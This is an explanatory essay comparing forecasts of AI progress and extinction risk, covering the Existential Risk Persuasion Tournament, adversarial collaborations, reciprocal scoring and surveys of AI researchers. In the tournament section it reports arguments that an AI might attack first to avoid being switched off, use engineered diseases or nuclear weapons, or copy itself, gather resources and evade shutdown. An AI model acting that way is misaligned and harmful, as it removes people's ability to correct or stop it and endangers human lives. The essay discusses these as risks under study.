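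Progress looks slower on another of the authors' checkpoints, the length of tasks AI can complete. In February they calculated that a world on the schedule of *AI 2027* would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The public models METR has measured reach 27 hours, and only at 50% success. Companies have better models that they haven't released, and the new tasks are harder, but 120 hours is more than two doublings away. So progress is ahead of the scenario on the speed of research and behind it on the length of tasks. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move such dates a great deal. His view seems to fit the evidence better than the authors' does, given how much depends on a single redacted assessment.

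### Where "AI as Normal Technology" predicts something different

The best-known rival forecast is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology safely. The AI Futures Project wrote a long reply, which helps clarify where the two forecasts conflict.

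Both sides expect progress to be continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a steadily growing part in AI research, with no single moment at which AI starts to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees, but compares its curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. A doubling of Anthropic's pace therefore fits both views, although only *AI 2027* predicted a figure in advance. Their forecasts diverge over the next year or so. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the November revision will look badly wrong.

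Even if AI quickly took over AI research, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI's benefits and risks come mostly from how people use it. They predict that adoption will stay slow where mistakes are costly. Hospitals and courts, for example, still mostly use simple statistical formulas to predict illness or reoffending. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors have started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, so this is weak evidence that AI will soon be trusted to decide alone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A better test would be how soon hospitals, courts and banks let AI make important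 decisions without human review.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit is how much data today's AI needs to learn. Researchers could test this now by giving new models an unfamiliar practical task and counting how many examples each one needs. If that number falls quickly from one generation to the next, the history of self-driving cars will be much weaker evidence that AI will learn other practical tasks slowly.

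Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable prediction is that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits what anyone can foresee. Such questions resolve within months, and researchers can use Brier scores to compare AI with teams of human forecasters on the same questions. If AI did clearly better and kept doing so, that would be evidence against their view of how far AI can surpass people, but it would not show that superintelligence will arrive in 2027.

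## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: disagreement that argument did not reduce

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other people forecast well. By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much.

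### What the two groups predicted

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament, which had 59 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after a second round of debate everyone forecast again.

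Two of the questions were about deaths caused by AI. A catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for the superforecasters and for the roughly 30 experts who specialised in AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
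| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high estimates answered that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might attack first to stop people from switching it off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

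The two groups disagreed less about whether AGI would arrive than about what would happen afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume AGI by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

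Part of the difference between 0.38% and 3% could come from how people turn a feeling that something is very unlikely into a number. In the organisers' survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker in the tournament, though nobody had tested this. The employee's reasons were that most experts already had opinions and that superforecasters are used to probabilities.

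Although the superforecasters' estimates were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of protecting humanity.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior probabilities can't keep disagreeing once they all know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone else knows them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in real disputes. Still, we might expect months of discussion to bring reasonable people somewhat closer.

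Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast could not embarrass them for decades. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

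The extreme forecasts for distant dates have another possible explanation. Anyone who accepts the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will expect fairly ordinary years followed by a disaster, so they will disagree with others mainly about the later dates. The overestimate is better evidence of bias, although people of all opinions tend to think others agree with them more than they do.

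Some participants blamed the format for the continued disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met no expert who knew much about machine learning. The organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15 questions, which left little time for the most important ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, as earlier progress had been, and McCluskey had little evidence ready to show them. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

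Other participants complained that the debate took place in written comments. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts may also have been unusually worried about AI to begin with, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

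### A longer argument between fewer people

If the tournament failed to reduce disagreement because its debate was too shallow, a deeper debate should have reduced it more. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Both groups read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

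Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. The gap shrank only from 8.4 to 7.7 in bits, a scale where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%. The discussion did not cause all of this narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

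Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not. Opponents in other fields often keep their views too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

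One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought it was a bad sign for the arguments about AI risk that they had not persuaded intelligent people with good track records and no particular reason to be biased. Another answered that the organisers had picked these superforecasters because they were sceptical. That is a fair objection to relying on this study alone, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were not picked for their views on AI, and the arguments did not persuade them either.

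### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe by 2100. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

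This is less surprising than it sounds. By the rule that Carlsmith applied to changes of mind, nobody can expect evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. If two people also agree on how likely the finding is, they can't expect it to narrow the gap between them either. They can expect one of them to move only if they disagree about the finding itself:

expected movement = (p₁ − p₂) × (y − n)

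Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second person give to the finding, and y and n are the probabilities that the first person would give to catastrophe if the finding occurred and if it did not. The result is how far the second person should expect the first person's probability of catastrophe to move towards their own.

Suppose Carla gives catastrophe a 25% chance. She sees a 50% chance that METR will report the dangerous abilities, and would move to 28% if it did and 22% if it didn't. Sam has the typical sceptic's numbers. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and would have gone from 0.1% to 1% on catastrophe if it happened. Sam should therefore expect Carla to come down by about three percentage points (0.49 × 6), while Carla should expect Sam to rise by less than half a point.

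The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research and from whether a major war broke out, perhaps because war would speed up investment in AI. Sceptics were looking for lethal new technologies or AI that actually tried to seize power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's effect on the economy or from most measures of its abilities, so a good test score in 2027 is unlikely to settle the dispute. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried.

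Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics saw 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

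These dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on a theory to explain why it will happen.

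The definition of catastrophe might also have exaggerated the gap. Another reader, about as worried as the concerned group, thought the definition covered only a quarter of the likely disasters, since AI could take power permanently and still let millions of people live. The organisers had asked about one milder outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The groups remained far apart, with a median of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

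### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

When argument doesn't resolve a disagreement, an outsider may still want to know which group to trust. The tournament's organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100, so for those they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) traces reciprocal scoring to a thought experiment by John Maynard Keynes. A newspaper asks its readers to choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and gives a prize to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win will pick the faces they expect other readers to pick. Reciprocal scoring is meant to make this incentive harmless by using forecasters with excellent records. If they are all likely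 to work out a good answer, the best way for each to predict the others' answers is to work out a good one too.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give a mathematical model of this. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which depends on the prize. The best forecast to submit is then:

forecast = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π)

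T is the forecaster's honest estimate, and M is the average they expect from the others. In the model, each forecaster has one unbiased clue about the truth and no other information, so T and M are the same and an honest answer earns the most money. But a forecaster who thinks the others are wrong has a reason to move their answer toward M. Someone who believes the risk is 20% (T), expects the others to average 3% (M), and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should submit 7.25%.

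Karger and Monrad's team recognized that forecasters could share a bias, but argued that this is unlikely among people with strong records. That is reasonable for questions like the ones on which the forecasters earned their records, but whether superforecasters share a bias about human extinction from AI is part of the dispute. Individual forecasters may also ignore information that only they have, or they may all settle on the first number that comes up in an internet search. The proposed remedies include large teams that share information freely and prizes for good explanations.

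The method did well in an experiment on short-run questions. Nearly 1,300 people answered ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and Covid cases less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third at random. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. The Brier score group did slightly better on a second measure that counted the whole range of each person's forecasts. But forecasters have no shared data about human extinction comparable to last week's oil price, which anyone can look up and which pulls everybody towards the right answer.

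Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so nobody had to misreport their beliefs to win. But readers may still reward conformity if they use the scores for predicting others (reciprocal scores) to decide whose beliefs to trust. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score had a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) had 0.24%. Both are far below the medians of their groups. If skill at predicting other forecasters indicates skill at predicting the future, this is evidence for the lower estimates.

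A simpler explanation is that people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think. In 1930, most geologists rejected continental drift. A geologist who accepted it could have predicted their answers, but one who rejected it would have found this easier. The superforecasters' advantage fits this explanation. They predicted other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did, but predicted experts' answers only about as well. Many of them also know one another and have spent years discussing forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores "imperfect proxies" for accuracy, and nobody yet knows how closely they track accuracy for forecasts 80 years ahead.

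### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts (counting each date separately) had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
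| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, or six bits. They are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. The results are good evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI would improve, but much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

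Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

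Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that continued the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

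Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, which is the most important result for the dispute about AI. The best short-run forecasters were about as worried as the worst, so nobody can use this record to show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is more credible. One estimate may still be better than the other, and forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods.

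One reason is that 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck affects each person's score, and random errors in a measurement hide real correlations. Suppose true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of AI risk, but skill accounts for only 30% of the variation in scores, with luck accounting for the rest. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is then:

0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16

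With a hundred forecasters, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so the researchers could easily miss a real correlation of that size.

The questions also favoured people who always expect the world to change slowly. They would have done well on most of the questions, whether or not AI is an exception. All the outcomes came within three years of the forecasts, so we can't tell from them who is better at forecasting 80 years ahead.

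More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

### What to do when an equal disagrees

Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, and neither is more tired or distracted than the other, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The philosopher David Christensen, who used this example in 2007, thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defended a similar rule, the equal weight view, in the same year. Under Elga's rule, you estimate how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed, before you hear the other person's answer.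 If your estimate is 50%, it should still be 50% after the disagreement.

If the sceptics and the concerned participants were equals in this sense, they should have met in the middle. That could be about 10% (the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12%) or 1.7% (the point halfway between them in bits). Either way, both groups would have had to move much further than they did.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. If the correct share of the bill is $43, the friend who added correctly has good reason to believe it, and the other friend's mistake doesn't cancel that reason. Kelly agrees that the disagreement is evidence too, but thinks people should weigh it together with everything else. On this view, the sceptics could justifiably move less than the concerned group if the arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, and the concerned group could justifiably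 move less if they are strong. But each group already believes it has judged the arguments correctly. Kelly's view can explain why one group was justified in hardly moving, but it doesn't help an outsider find out which. It would justify both only if their different starting points were both reasonable, a possibility that Aumann's theorem excludes.

Both views also assume that people can recognise an equal. The friends at the restaurant can, because they have divided many bills and checked the results. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within months. The experts know more about their subjects but have no comparable record. Nobody has a record of predicting whether a new technology will destroy humanity. The two groups scored nearly equally on the 38 questions, but being equally good at forecasting things like hydrogen prices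 doesn't mean they are equally good at forecasting human extinction.

Elga thought that in messy disputes people often have no reason to regard their opponents as equally good judges. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so each already thinks the other reasons badly about them. Disagreements in the tournament were linked in a similar way. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, and the groups in the later study disagreed about how fast the world can change and how far to trust theory. A concerned participant could say that the sceptics' excellent forecasting in normal times doesn't stop them from judging unprecedented events poorly.

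This reply is too convenient, because the sceptics can dismiss the concerned group in the same way. Christensen argues that people must judge an opponent's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed reasoning. The superforecasters have better general forecasting records and the sceptics worked longer on the joint project, but the experts made better forecasts of AI progress. Neither group is clearly more reliable on these grounds, so on Christensen's view both should have revised their forecasts considerably.

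Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced the same problem as an outsider. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the estimates of both groups in the tournament, and could find no good excuse for ignoring so many well-qualified people. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, but went no further because the sceptics' arguments seemed poor in McCluskey's account of the debate. Kelly would allow him to take that into account, but Christensen would object that he was judging the forecasters by the arguments on which they disagreed with him.

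Disagreement should especially trouble people with very low estimates. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% admits a 10% chance that the concerned group has judged the evidence correctly and that the right figure is 20%. The sceptic's estimate should then be at least 2%, about 17 times as high. A concerned participant who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right only has to lower their estimate from 20% to about 10%. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic has to be almost certain that the other group is wrong. The calculation only applies if the sceptic has independent reason to respect the other group's judgment. Otherwise, anyone could raise the sceptic's estimate just by announcing a high number.

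## Surveys of AI researchers: what agreement among experts shows

Only about 30 of the tournament's experts specialised in AI, and many of the experts had ties to a movement that worries about AI. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers include people who have hardly thought about catastrophe. These surveys show what researchers believe. To treat their answers as evidence about the future, we also need some reason to think they would have answered differently if a different future were coming.

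### One question, two dates

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people, nearly everyone who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Katja Grace, who led the survey, also found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's audit.

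One randomly chosen group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

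Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the occupations group gave later dates than the tasks group. What people read just before they answered may be part of the reason. The occupations group had already estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a late date for all jobs. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, like the problems on which developers test AI.

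Another change of wording had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In the raw answers, shown in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent who named years gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

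Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The combined forecast still leaves out most of the disagreement. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski also checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

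Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable". That seems about right for the dates respondents predicted. Fewer than 8% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so most probably worked out an answer while taking the survey.

### What the extinction figures show

The researchers also estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Some respondents instead estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one.

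The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. On the broader question, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, and on the narrower one, 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after looking through the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had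 carefully analysed the risk.

The complaint about the assumption doesn't apply to the extinction questions, which did not include it and produced similar medians. But asking about extinction may itself suggest that it is a serious possibility. Someone who has never considered the subject may type 5% to mean "unlikely", but would give a far smaller number in a different format, as the public did in the tournament organisers' survey.

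Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of people who decline to take part because of their opinions. Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, cites a tiny informal poll in which such people might have been about 10% of those who didn't respond, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which Grace says is still 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that result. Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond, nobody can rule out other kinds of bias. Still, it is fairly safe to say that many AI researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

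Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of those invited responded. The forecast dates moved earlier, to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, leaving a gap of 56 years. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, but much of this may again be due to respondents favouring round numbers, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

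The forecast date for all tasks was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Armstrong and Sotala had found that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they are made. The 2023 and 2024 surveys fell inside that range, but those of 2016 and 2022 did not, so respondents have at least been changing their forecasts in response to something. They also made a large mistake in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved Navier–Stokes within three years. Researchers at the leading companies might have known better, but they were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found people to survey.

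### A panel that answers every month

When a survey is repeated with new people, its results can change because opinions have changed or because different people answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues designed, partly avoids this ambiguity by questioning the same people every month. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it as a three-year project. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, 277 experts answered its second wave, alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, while 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 did research at policy think tanks, so the panel's "median expert" represents a different mix of professions from AI Impacts' median respondent.

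Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey wave of April and May 2026. In that wave, AGI meant AI on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the year in which they would agree, if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050.

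The experts' forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which makes 60% overall, so the overall forecast reaches 50% in about 2057.

In mid-2025, the panel had also predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given AI's rapid progress in that time, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

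The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. When the wave began on 20 April, the best AI model's 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Part of the jump may be due to when METR published, and one result can't show that the same people are wrong about 2050. But the result fits a pattern of experts and superforecasters underestimating AI's progress on tests.

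The wording used to report this panel's results also caused a problem. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of that year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, for example, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then have answered 25% for rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

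### Different people, different answers

Researchers have put similar questions about catastrophe to very different groups.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same | Median about 50% |
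| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same as in 2023, word for word | Median 10% |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers, University College London | What worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the Harvard figure, which comes from answers collected before the event. People who attend an evening event about AI existential risk are not typical, and the organisers attribute the gap between this audience and the AI researchers partly to that. The organisers also added a qualification to the question and asked it at least two years after the researchers were surveyed.

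Self-selection was even stronger among the safety leaders. They were attending a private summit on existential risk, and few people who consider a danger negligible build a career on it. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them influential essays containing those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had formed their opinions long before. They can both be right, and either way the 25% is weak evidence of what a neutral expert would think. The leaders also expected AGI much sooner than the panel did, with a median of 2033, even though their definition included physical jobs.

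The University College London team, by contrast, asked an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by members of the team, reports that researchers mostly aren't concerned. But a person can name only one greatest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. The London survey had a response rate of only 4%, which makes it more vulnerable to selection bias, though the direction of that bias is hard to guess.

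Definitions also affect whether experts think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said it had. In that poll, AGI meant only a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. A researcher could consistently say such a system exists and still expect to wait decades for AGI as the panel defined it, which has to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

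The language models gave the most uniform estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked models from 33 developers the question about existential risk five times at each reasoning setting. Estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% across the middle 90% of models, compared with 0% to 70% across the middle 90% of human researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, and estimates varied less among newer models.

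The models' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 human experts who had worked separately. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the researchers' surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If three different chatbots all answer 10%, they may be drawing on the same few surveys.

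### When agreement is evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how agreement among many people can be much more reliable than any of them. Suppose n people answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, then:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k above n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that if each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40%, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

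So the theorem helps only if people do better than chance and don't make the same mistakes. Suppose all 101 people rely on the same textbook, which is misleading on one question in five. Each person has a 70% chance of being right when the textbook is sound and a 20% chance when it is misleading, which is still 60% on average (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). The majority is almost always right when the textbook is sound and almost always wrong when it isn't, so it is right about 80% of the time, and asking another thousand readers of the same textbook won't raise that figure noticeably.

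Something similar happens with averages of numerical forecasts. If n people make errors of the same typical size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in a thousand people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, the average forecast is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. AI researchers read the same papers, watch the same product launches and hear the same famous colleagues, so their errors could easily be more correlated than that. The large sample makes the AI Impacts surveys a precise measure of what researchers think, but it adds little to the accuracy of the forecasts about 2047.

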